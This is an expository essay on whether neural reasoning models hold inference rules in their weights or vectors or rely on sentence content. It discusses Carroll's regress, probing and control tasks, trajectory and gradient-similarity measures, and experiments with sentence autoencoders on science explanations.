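# Whether Neural Reasoning Models Encode Rules or Sentence Content

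## Rules, content and where a network could hold them

Neural reasoning models are neural networks that take premises stated in ordinary language and produce a conclusion that should follow from them. Such a network may have learned an inference rule, a general way of getting from premises to a conclusion that works whatever the premises are about. It may instead reach good conclusions only because it learned facts about particular subjects, and the words that go with them, in training. The two kinds of network can give the same answers on familiar material but differ on unfamiliar material, so anyone who wants to predict or correct a model's reasoning has to find out which kind it is.

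A small example comes from Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Natural Language Inference through Lexical Inference Types*:

- A scar on the knee is a kind of scar.
- A scar is an acquired characteristic.
- So a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic.

The content of this inference is its subject matter, which here is scars, knees, and the difference between what a body acquires and what it inherits. Its form is the pattern that remains without that content: X is a kind of Y, a Y is P, so X is P. Zhang and colleagues describe the step as an operation on a graph of the sentence's meaning. Replacing "a scar" in the second premise with "a scar on the knee" gives the conclusion, and doing so doesn't require knowing what a scar is. The same operation derives "a kestrel is a bird of prey" from "a kestrel is a kind of falcon" and "a falcon is a bird of prey."

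Another useful comparison keeps the content fixed and changes the form. A scar on the knee is a kind of scar, and a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic, so a scar is an acquired characteristic. All three statements are true and use almost the same words as the valid argument, but the conclusion no longer follows from the premises. The same form would take us from "a penguin is a kind of bird" and "a penguin is flightless" to the false conclusion that a bird is flightless. A network that relies on content will tend to accept the invalid scar argument along with the valid one. Researchers call this tendency a content effect.

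Everyday reasoning does not always divide neatly into formal and content-based inference, and Zhang and colleagues place the explanations they study between the two. In one of their examples, blacktop is made of asphalt concrete and asphalt has a smooth surface, so a blacktop has a smooth surface. That inference seems fine, but the same pattern fails for bread, which is made of flour, because flour is a powder and bread is not. A network that accepted the first argument and rejected the second would be using content correctly. Sensitivity to content therefore does not by itself show that a rule is missing.

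### The parts of a network

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a neural network as a collection of small computing units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to produce a single number. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 1 computes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. (Most units then pass the result through another simple function.) Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The output, here 5, is called an activation and changes with the input. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

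A unit with weights 1 and 1 adds its two inputs. It outputs 5 when given 2 and 3, and also when given 1 and 4. The rule of addition is in the weights but not in the activation, because nothing about a 5 shows that addition produced it.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for its meaning. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, several hundred locate a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the embedding space. Words with similar meanings tend to be close together in this space. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, *sweet* is closer to *honey* and *candy* than to *soup*. Whole sentences also get vectors. The vector of activations that a network computes for a particular input is the network's representation of that input.

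Most current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, call the standard architecture for large models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part (Ontario Tech University, *Foundations of Transformer-Based Language Modeling*, 2026). Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, while the feed-forward part, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), processes one token at a time. For attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value moves to the first token's position. In the scar example, attention could move "acquired characteristic" from the second premise to the position where the network is writing its conclusion.

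An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns text into vectors. A decoder produces text, token by token. Some models have both, and others, including the GPT family, have only a decoder. An autoencoder has both and is trained to compress a sentence into a vector and then rebuild the sentence from that vector. Its latent space is the space of those vectors.

The last notion is the gradient. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong an output is. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and training moves each weight the opposite way. The earlier unit, with weights 2 and −1, put out 5 for the inputs 3 and 1. Suppose the right answer was 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error (5 − 4 = 1) times the inputs, which is (3, 1). A step of one tenth against it changes the weights to 1.7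 and −1.1, and the output becomes 5.1 − 1.1 = 4. A different example would have changed the weights differently. Comparing gradients can therefore show whether two examples, say two substitutions about unrelated subjects, push the weights in the same direction.

### Four things that "encodes the rule" can mean

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with labels for the type of inference, found that its representations separated by type, and took this to indicate that the inference rule "is encoded in the latent space". Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, say instead that training with rule labels encodes the rule in the encoder's weights, and that the separation in latent space follows from that. Their paper opens by contrasting memorisation with rule-based inference, yet it defines reasoning rules as "memorised input-output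 patterns", and a footnote excludes generalisation over rules from the work's aims. These are different claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the network's outputs conform to the rule on familiar inputs. This could be true even if the network follows a different rule. Saul Kripke, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), imagines someone who has never dealt with a number above 57. All of that person's sums so far agree with both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Past answers cannot show which of the two the person was computing. Deviant rules can also depend on subject matter. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, offers "schmodus ponens": from P and "if P then Q" infer Q, unless P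 and Q are about geometry. Similarly, a network that substitutes correctly only in elementary science would get a perfect score on a test of elementary science.

A stronger claim is that the outputs conform to the rule on new content. A tester can check this by asking for 68 + 57, or by supplying premises with invented words, such as "a wug is a kind of dax" and "a dax is an acquired characteristic". Accuracy can be much lower on new content than on old. In a baseline test from the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small decoder-only model, got 38% of mathematical derivations right and under 2% of derivations from outside the training distribution. Success on new content is much better evidence than success on old content, but it is still a finite list of successes, so Kripke's sceptic can always redefine quaddition to differ from addition just past the last case tried.

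One can also claim that an identifiable mechanism in the weights carries out the rule. For substitution, that might be a set of attention and feed-forward components that find whatever term the two premises share and attach the second premise's predicate to the first premise's subject. Some components do respond to a role rather than to particular words. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Manning and colleagues on attention components that link direct objects to their verbs, though this is far from drawing a conclusion. Kripke argues that even a machine built to add does not settle what its owner means by "plus". The question about networks is more modest, because it concerns only how the network computes its outputs, and the wiring is relevant to that.

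This third claim does not follow from the second. A network might handle new content well through so many overlapping components that nobody can pick out a mechanism. A mechanism also does not guarantee good outputs, because another part of the network that favours believable conclusions may override it.

A separate claim is that a representation carries a label for the rule that applies. In their 2023 experiments, Zhang and colleagues supplied such labels themselves by writing the inference type in front of the premises. Given the two premises about blacktop and asphalt, the model concluded that blacktop has a smooth surface when the label was property inheritance, and that asphalt and blacktop have the same surface when the label was conjunction. With the label for argument substitution, it produced "the blacktop is made of smooth surface", which is roughly what blind substitution would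 give. These examples are hand-picked, since the researchers had no reference answers to score against, but they illustrate that a label selects an operation which something else has to perform. A representation could therefore carry the label for a rule even if the model could not apply that rule.

### Carroll's regress

Could a network hold the rule just as it holds the premises, as one more item in its representations? There is an old argument that this cannot be the whole story. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, told of a Tortoise who accepts two statements from Euclid:

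- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise asks him to suppose that it accepts A and B but not yet the link between them and Z. So Achilles writes the link in his notebook as (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but asks what takes it from A, B and C to Z. Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still doesn't accept Z and requires an (E). When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full, with a thousand and one steps written down and several million to come.

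The same applies to the scar inference. If the sentence "if X is a kind of Y and a Y is P, then X is P" is added to its premises, a system that only stores sentences now stores three of them but still cannot derive the conclusion. Deriving it requires matching X to "a scar on the knee" and Y to "a scar", then writing the result. In a network, the trained weights determine the computation that does this. The adding unit likewise held the numbers as activations and the addition in its weights.

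Scholars disagree about how much to read into the dialogue. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a set of essays also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that over 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution. This section relies on the least contested point, the distinction between a premise and a rule. Engel calls it the moral most often drawn from the story and finds it in Carroll's letter to the editor of *Mind*, which treats the validity of a step as separate from the truth of its parts.

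The argument shows little about which rules a network must contain. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, points out that Carroll establishes a need for rules that are not premises but hardly touches on which rules these must be; a single one would satisfy the argument. Ordinary computers work in a similar way. They store programs in memory as data, and a fixed processor carries out whatever program is there. A language model could likewise read the substitution rule in its prompt, hold it in its activations, and apply it with general machinery for following stated conditionals. The weights would then contain a rule for following conditionals, but not the substitution rule itself.

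Carroll also leaves open whether a network that applies a rule represents which rule it is applying. A person who is adding can usually report it. The adding unit has no representation that corresponds to such a report, but a larger network might, and it might use that representation to choose between operations. A network could also represent a rule without applying it. On one reading that Engel discusses, the Tortoise understands and accepts C but is not moved to infer anything. A network whose vectors carry the label "substitution" but which fails to substitute would be in the same position.

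A defender of the Tortoise can appeal to the familiar distinction between accepting a rule as a guide to action and accepting it merely as a truth. Simchen, in *Rules and Self-Citation*, finds this defence unsatisfactory and prefers to treat rules as representations of behaviour, which people use for theoretical or practical purposes. Likewise, "substitute the argument" is primarily a researcher's description of what a network does, and experiments are needed to determine whether anything inside the network corresponds to it.

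### What each answer predicts

A network could hold a rule in its weights, in its vectors, in both, or not hold it as a rule at all. Carroll's argument implies that a rule held only in the vectors would be a label with no mechanism to apply it. The four possibilities lead to different predictions about how the network handles new content and what measurements inside it would show. These measurements include probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as the inference type, from the network's representations. They also include interventions, in which an experimenter changes activations or weights and observes the output.

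| Where the rule is | Conclusions on new content | Measurements inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights only | Correct, even with invented words | Vectors may group by topic and show no inference type; disabling the mechanism spoils substitution on every topic |
| In the vectors only, as a label | Unreliable | A probe reads the type, even where the conclusion is wrong; swapping the label does not yield the other rule's conclusion |
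| In both | Correct | A probe reads the type; swapping the label switches the operation on the same premises; disabling the mechanism spoils the conclusion and can leave the label readable |
| Nowhere as a rule | Worse as the content gets less familiar | Vectors group by topic and wording, and any grouping by type fades once the wording is matched; damage to the weights hurts some topics and spares others |

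Real networks will rarely fit one row exactly. A model may have a mechanism for substitution but none for conjunction, or one that works only on short sentences. Failure with invented words is also ambiguous, because a network with a sound rule may still mishandle tokens that were rare in its training data.

Even so, the table shows the limits of a single measurement. Vectors would group by inference type if the rule were in both the weights and the vectors, but they would also do so if they held only a label for the type, and these two cases differ completely on new content. If the vectors do not group by type, the weights may still apply the rule correctly, as in the adding unit.

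## How separation between inference types is measured

Whether a network's vectors group by inference type depends partly on what counts as grouping. Researchers use several measures, and these can disagree about the same vectors. Suppose a network represents each inference by just two numbers. The first is 5 for an inference about scars and −5 for one about falcons. The second is 1 for an argument substitution and −1 for a conjunction. The four combinations give the points (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). Four common measures score these points as follows, depending on whether the researcher labels them by type or by topic:

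| Measure | Labelled by inference type | Labelled by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 4% | 96% |
| Average silhouette | −0.39 | 0.80 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Representational similarity (correlation) | −0.48 | 1.00 |

The second number always identifies the inference type, and the probe detects this. Topic dominates the other three measures because it spreads the points five times as far as inference type does.

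### Measures on single vectors

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, which is the unit vector w that gives w·h the largest variance across all the vectors h. (The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results.) The analysis then finds the direction at right angles to w with the most remaining variance, and so on. A principal component plot shows where each vector lies along the first two directions. In the example, the variance is 25 for topic and 1 for type, so the first component is the topic and carries 25/26 of the total. Real networks have hundreds of dimensions, and two or three features that vary more than the inference type are enough to keep it from showing in the plot. If the vectors do cluster by type, then the type, or something that goes along with it, accounts for much of the variation. The absence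 of clusters is only weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the type, also because variance is a poor proxy for a feature's importance to the computation, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases*.

The silhouette puts a number on clustering. For one vector, let a be its average distance to the other vectors with the same label, and b its average distance to the vectors of the nearest other label. Its silhouette is

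s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which lies between −1 and 1, and the score for the whole set is the average. Take the point (5, 1) with the points labelled by type. The only other substitution is at (−5, 1), so a = 10. The two conjunctions are 2 and 10.2 away, so b = 6.1 and s = (6.1 − 10)/10 = −0.39. A high score means that the types form compact groups with gaps between them. A score near or below zero means that they don't, but a straight line may still divide them perfectly, as it does here.

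A linear probe tests whether inference types can be separated linearly. For each type, it computes a score w·h + b from the model's vector h, with a separate w and b per type, and predicts the type with the highest score. The researcher trains it on some vectors and measures its accuracy on others. High accuracy means that the type, or something correlated with it, can be read along some direction, even one with little variance. Low accuracy means that the probe could not easily read the type linearly, but the vectors may still encode it nonlinearly, or the probe may have had too little training data.

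A probe can also reach high accuracy through its own learning. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example from part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using any information about the word's grammatical role. Similarly, if most of the inferences about scars in a dataset are substitutions, a probe for inference type can score well by recognising which inferences are about scars.

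Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only do well on this control task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

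They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes would have looked equally informative from their accuracy on the real tags alone. Cutting the extra layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and kept accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

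The two probes also made different kinds of mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often tagged it correctly. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. A probe for inference types with the same capacity could identify "substitution" by combining separate cues that the network never combines.

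A control task for inference types must assign its random types to something that recurs across examples, such as the topic or the subject noun. In Hewitt and Liang's design, a word's random tag helps on the test set only if the word also occurred in training. If every pair of premises occurs only once and gets its own random type, no probe can beat chance on the control, so any probe that succeeds on the real task will have high selectivity.

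How to interpret the result is disputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The interpretation of high selectivity seems too generous. A topic-based control detects a probe that memorises topics, but inference type might still correlate with sentence length, or with the word "and" in conjunctions.

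The four points show why low selectivity calls for caution. If the control task labels scars "substitution" and falcons "conjunction", a probe that uses the first number gets that task entirely right, so selectivity is zero even though the second number still encodes the type perfectly. Control accuracy is high here because the representation makes topics easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy depends on the representation in practice too, as accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang use the same dependence when they compare ELMo's layers. The second layer gives slightly lower tagging accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because words are harder to identify from it.

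*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a different objection, that control tasks remove ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it is always one or the other, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. The paper instead compares what a probe learns from the full vectors with what it learns from a version without context. The choice between the two criteria may matter less than this objection implies, because according to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), they approximate the same quantity with very similar errors, provided that both use the probe's loss rather than its accuracy.

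*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Memorised labels take many bits to transmit, so the measure penalises memorisation without a search for the most selective probe.

Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of distance without using a classifier. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of vectors, lists the distances a hypothesis predicts (0 for two inferences of the same type, 1 for different types), and correlates the two lists. A high correlation means that the hypothesis accounts for the overall layout of the space, while a low or negative one means that something else does. In the example, pairs that share a topic are 2 apart and pairs that share a type are 10 apart, so the correlation is −0.48 for type and almost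 exactly 1 for topic. Among pairs with different topics, however, those of the same type are 10 apart and those of different types are 10.2 apart, so the effect of type is small but entirely consistent.

### Measures on sequences of steps

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent a model's progress through an argument as a path of vectors, one for each step. They give the model the argument one step at a time, with all the earlier steps as context. For step t, they average the final-layer vectors of that step's tokens to get the vector y_t. They then compare the paths of two arguments in three ways.

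Position similarity is the average cosine between the two arguments' vectors at the same step. The cosine of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. High position similarity means that the two arguments pass through similar regions of the space, which can easily happen because they share a topic or a language.

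Velocity similarity instead uses the changes y_t − y_(t−1). Taking differences removes whatever stays constant across steps. For example, if every vector in an argument about weather is the sum of a fixed weather part and a part that depends on the step, subtraction removes the weather part. High velocity similarity then suggests that the vectors of the two arguments change in the same directions at the same steps.

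Low velocity similarity is harder to interpret, because a single rule can move different inputs in different directions. The measure does work for a rule that adds (3, 0) to every input. Such a rule sends (1, 0) to (4, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 1). Both differences are (3, 0), so their cosine is 1.

A rule that rotates its input by 90 degrees sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The differences between output and input are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0, as it would be for two unrelated operations, even though the same rule produced both outputs. Comparing difference vectors can therefore miss rules that work like rotation, although it detects rules that work like addition. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes the general point that a shared mechanism might appear as a common direction, a rotation or some other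 transformation, and that there is no guarantee in advance that the chosen metric is the right one.

A researcher who suspects a rotation can fit one matrix that maps inputs to outputs and test it on inputs not used in the fitting. The new inputs are essential because a flexible enough map will fit any small set of examples. A single example can't even distinguish a rotation from the addition of a fixed vector, since adding (−1, 1) to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), and so does rotating (1, 0) by 90 degrees counterclockwise.

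Zhou and colleagues' third measure, Menger curvature, can detect some rotations. It takes three consecutive points on a path and finds the circle that passes through them. The curvature is one over the circle's radius R. With u = y_t − y_(t−1) and v = y_(t+1) − y_t, this works out as

1/R = 2√(1 − cos²(u, v)) / ‖y_(t+1) − y_(t−1)‖.

The distance in the denominator is the length of u + v, although the paper's derivation mistakenly writes v − u. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two moves are at right angles, so the cosine is 0, and the first and last points are √2 apart. The curvature is therefore 2/√2, or about 1.41. Three points on a straight line have curvature 0. To compare two arguments, Zhou and colleagues correlate their curvatures across the steps. A high correlation means the two paths bend sharply and gently at the same points.

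Applying the 90-degree rotation twice to (1, 0) gives the path (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), and applying it twice to (0, 1) gives (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1). The velocities of the two paths have cosine 0 at each step, but their curvature is the same because both paths lie on a circle of radius 1. However, different rules can also produce paths with the same curvature, even when their velocities differ. For example, repeatedly adding (3, 0) and repeatedly adding (0, 3) both give straight paths with curvature 0, but their velocities have cosine 0. Two arguments could also have matching curvature for reasons other than logic, such as both switching from long general premises to short particular facts at the same step.

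### Gradient similarity

None of these measures looks at the weights, as a comparison of gradients does. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, asked whether a training step that helps a network with one example also helps it with another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, a small step of size ε that reduces the loss on the first changes the loss on the second by about

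−ε g₁·g₂.

A positive dot product between two examples' gradients means that learning the first example helps with the second, and a negative one means that it hurts. Dividing the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine between them, which is the gradient similarity.

The unit with weights 2 and −1 from the previous section had the gradient (3, 1) for the inputs 3 and 1. Suppose a second example has inputs 1 and 2 and the right answer −1. The unit outputs 0, so the error is again 1 and the gradient is (1, 2). The dot product of the two gradients is 5, so a step of one hundredth on the first example should lower the loss on the second by about 0.05. The actual decrease is 0.049. The gradient similarity is 5/(√10 × √5), or 0.71.

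To measure separation between inference types, the researcher averages the similarity for pairs of the same type and, separately, for pairs of different types, leaving out each example's similarity to itself, which is always 1. A high average within types and one near zero between them would mean that training on one substitution helps with other substitutions and, if the training steps are small, has little effect on conjunctions. These averages describe how the network would learn next from its current weights, but they don't show whether those weights already contain a mechanism for substitution.

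Fort and colleagues made such comparisons mostly between classes of images, and their results give reasons for caution. Gradients within a class were already aligned before training, perhaps because the images shared crude features such as average colour. Once the network began to overfit, similarity fell towards zero even within classes. Low similarity between two substitutions might therefore mean that the network treats them as different operations, or only that it has started to memorise them one by one.

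Subject matter also affected the gradients. Fort and colleagues trained a network to sort images into 100 classes, using labels that did not include the broader groups these classes belong to. Images from different classes in the same group had more similar gradients than a typical pair of images. Two inferences about birds would probably also have more similar gradients than a typical pair, whatever their inference types.

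Another problem with dividing by length is that the cosine gives tiny gradients as much weight as large ones and is undefined when a gradient is zero, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Examples that a model already gets right tend to have tiny gradients.

In their 2025 paper on autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues argue from kernel theory and treat near-zero gradient similarity between rules as a sign that the encoder separates them. Their model receives the rule's name as part of its input, and a very small model can illustrate how this affects the measure.

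Let the content be (1, 0) for scars or (0, 1) for falcons, and the rule label (1, 0) for substitution or (0, 1) for conjunction. (A one-hot label like this is a list with a single 1 in the position of the chosen label.) The input joins the two, so a substitution about scars is (1, 0, 1, 0). The model is a single unit with four weights, so the gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input.

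| Pair of examples | Gradients | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different rules | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Same rule, different content | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Different rule and content | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 |

Sharing a topic raises the similarity by the same amount as sharing a rule. If all the substitutions in a dataset are about scars and all the conjunctions are about falcons, the topics alone produce a similarity of 1 within types and 0 between them. Deleting the rule labels from the input would not change these numbers, even though they look like perfect separation of rules.

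When topics are balanced across the rules, a fair comparison holds the difference in content constant. Pairs with different content have similarity 0.5 if they share a rule and 0 if they don't, so the rule label affects similarity. This effect comes directly from the input. The gradients don't depend on the weights, so an untrained model gives the same values, and this model cannot carry out either rule. Changing the value of the active label from 1 to 3 raises the similarity of pairs that share only a rule to 0.9 and lowers that of pairs that share only content to 0.1.

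The choice of gradient can change the sign of the similarity. Zhang and colleagues' formulas use the gradient of the model's output, while Fort and colleagues use the gradient of the loss. If the loss is again half the squared error, its gradient for each example is the output gradient multiplied by that example's error. If the output is too high on one substitution and too low on another, their similarity becomes −0.5.

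### Controls for a sound comparison

The first requirement is that every inference type occur with the same topics, equally often, so that differences in topic cannot be mistaken for differences in type. Zhou and colleagues largely meet this requirement by writing each of 30 logical patterns for 20 topics and in four languages, but their wording is less well matched. In their printed example, the weather and finance versions both begin with two "if ..., then ..." steps, and the sixth step of each refers back to steps one and five. Arguments with the same logic therefore share phrases in the same places, which alone could make their velocities similar. Paraphrasing the steps and removing the cross-references would test this.

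Paths also need to match in length and in the position of the steps. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that longer paths look less direct whichever model produces them, so its comparison was meaningful only after a statistical correction for length. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that successive reasoning steps occupy different regions of the space, even in models without reasoning training. If one inference type tends to come early in an argument and another late, a probe for type might only be detecting position. Heavy matching can also make the examples unrealistic. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) objects that Zhou and colleagues' results rest on idealised logical structures, unlike the noisy text that models usually process.

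Testing a probe on held-out vocabulary guards against memorised associations between words and inference types. If a researcher splits the examples at random, inferences about the same topic, such as scars, will appear in both the probe's training set and its test set. It is better to keep whole topics, with their content words, out of training. Researchers can also rename the terms in a problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, in versions that replace the names of the actions and of the relations between blocks. It compares a model's vector for each action with the average vector for that action across many namings, after centring the vectors to remove the part they all share. Any similarity that remains after the renaming cannot come from the familiar names.

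Shuffled labels show how large a score can arise by chance. The researcher reassigns the inference types at random, repeats the whole analysis, and does this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the resulting p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four reach it, p is 5/101, just under 0.05. Where inference types and topics are correlated, the labels should be shuffled within each topic. This keeps the correlation, so a probe that relies on topic alone will do about as well on the shuffled data as on the real data. Ordinary shuffling breaks the correlation, so such a probe would pass the test.

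Zhou and colleagues use a different shuffle, which changes the order of the steps in an argument. This disrupts the logical sequence but also moves the shared phrases out of alignment, so either effect could cause a drop in similarity.

An untrained network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of a score can be reached without training the network. *The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a pretrained language encoder. Probes on every layer predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

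This happens because random layers preserve much of the information in the words. The same paper probed Pythia-160m, a small decoder-only model, for the latitude and longitude of places. The token embeddings of the place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% was still readable after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers added only a little to what the embeddings provided, though by the end they were clearly ahead of the random ones. An inference type with its own typical words, as conjunction has "and", would likewise be partly readable from an untrained network, so only the trained network's advantage over the untrained one can count as learned.

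Running a control task can show a difference between two networks whose probe accuracies are nearly equal. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on ELMo's basic word vectors and got 96.3% of the tags right with a linear probe, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training had taught that layer almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

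## Experiments with sentence encoders given inference-type labels

A vector that represents two premises has to hold much of their content, so any sign of the inference type will be mixed in with it. *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2022; published at CoNLL 2025) studies how a trained sentence space arranges content. It deals with single sentences and involves no inference, but it gives an idea of the content structure that an inference type would have to be distinguished from.

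### Regions for words in their roles

The paper's unit of content is a word together with its semantic role, the part it plays in what the sentence describes. In "animals require oxygen for survival", "animals" is the agent, "require" the predicate, "oxygen" the thing required and "survival" the purpose. "Animals" as an agent and "animals" as the thing eaten count as different features.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the sentences sharing a feature fill a convex cone, a region that contains the sum of any two of its vectors and any positive multiple of each. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors between the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cone. Adding (2, 0) and (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which is inside the cone, but subtracting (2, 0) from (1, 1) gives (−1, 1), which is outside. A sentence lies where the cones of its features intersect.

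The experiments used Optimus, an autoencoder with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, which compresses each sentence into 32 numbers. The training sentences were short science statements. An automatic tool assigned each sentence a sequence of roles, and the encoder received this sequence along with the sentence, so the model did not have to learn to identify them.

The results of addition and subtraction were roughly consistent with the theory of intersecting cones. Adding "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" led to sentences such as "animals eat plants", while subtracting "the water is warm" from "water vapor is invisible" led to "quartz is usually very small in size". However, any feature that a simple linear test can detect would behave the same way, because if w·u and w·v are both positive, so is w·(u + v), but w·(u − v) can have either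 sign. The result therefore suggests that features are linearly readable, a weaker claim than the full theory.

To measure separation, the researchers trained a decision tree, a classifier that asks yes-or-no questions about one dimension at a time:

| Features to tell apart | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate "causes" or "means" | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Argument "water" or "something" | 0.95 | 0.48 |
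| Conditional or simple sentence | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Recall is the share of a class's examples that the classifier correctly identifies. If both figures in the second row come from the same test, the accuracy of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. With two equally large classes, accuracy is the average of the two recalls, so a recall of 0.48 would limit it to 0.74. Accuracy can reach 0.95 only if the poorly recognised class makes up less than a tenth of the test, and in that case a classifier that always guessed the other class would score over 0.90.

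Accuracy is lowest, at 0.58, for whether a sentence is a conditional, the only property in the table that concerns form. This is close to chance if the classes are balanced, although a linear probe that combined dimensions might do better. The vectors do reflect form to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues grouped them into 20 clusters and inspected the results, they found one cluster of conditionals about physics and chemistry and another of conditionals about animals and plants. Sentences with "is a kind of" were also split among several clusters by topic.

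The paper's plots offer weaker support. The original sentences did not separate well by feature, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to having too few sentences per feature. They generated more points by varying the existing vectors, kept those that decoded to a sentence with the same feature, and obtained visible clusters. But points generated around a sentence tend to stay near it, and a plotting method that preserves neighbourhoods can show them as a separate cluster even if the feature as a whole has no region of its own.

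In a more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues changed the sentence vectors and examined the output. They followed the decision tree from "causes" to "means", altering one dimension after another in 100 sentences, and 71 ended up with the intended predicate. For example, "fire causes chemical change" became "fire means chemical change". The decoder evidently uses these differences, but it doesn't separate them well, since further changes along the same path produced "waste means igneous metal". The paper lists significant overlap between the regions as a limitation.

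### Inference types as operations on meaning graphs

The scar argument belongs to a catalogue of inference types that Zhang, Carvalho, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas built from EntailmentBank, a dataset of explanations in elementary science. They labelled 5,134 steps, each with two premises and a conclusion. Chapter 8 of Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), presents a later version of the work.

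The definitions use Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph in which the nodes are concepts and the links are roles. In the graph for "liquids can flow", an argument link joins "flow" to "liquid". Given the second premise "milk is a kind of liquid", argument substitution replaces "liquid" with "milk" to produce "milk can flow".

Predicate substitution does the same to a verb. From "food contains nutrients and energy for living things" and "to contain something can mean to store something", it derives "food stores nutrients and energy for living things". Frame conjunction leaves both graphs whole and joins them with "and", as in "photosynthesis stores energy and respiration releases energy".

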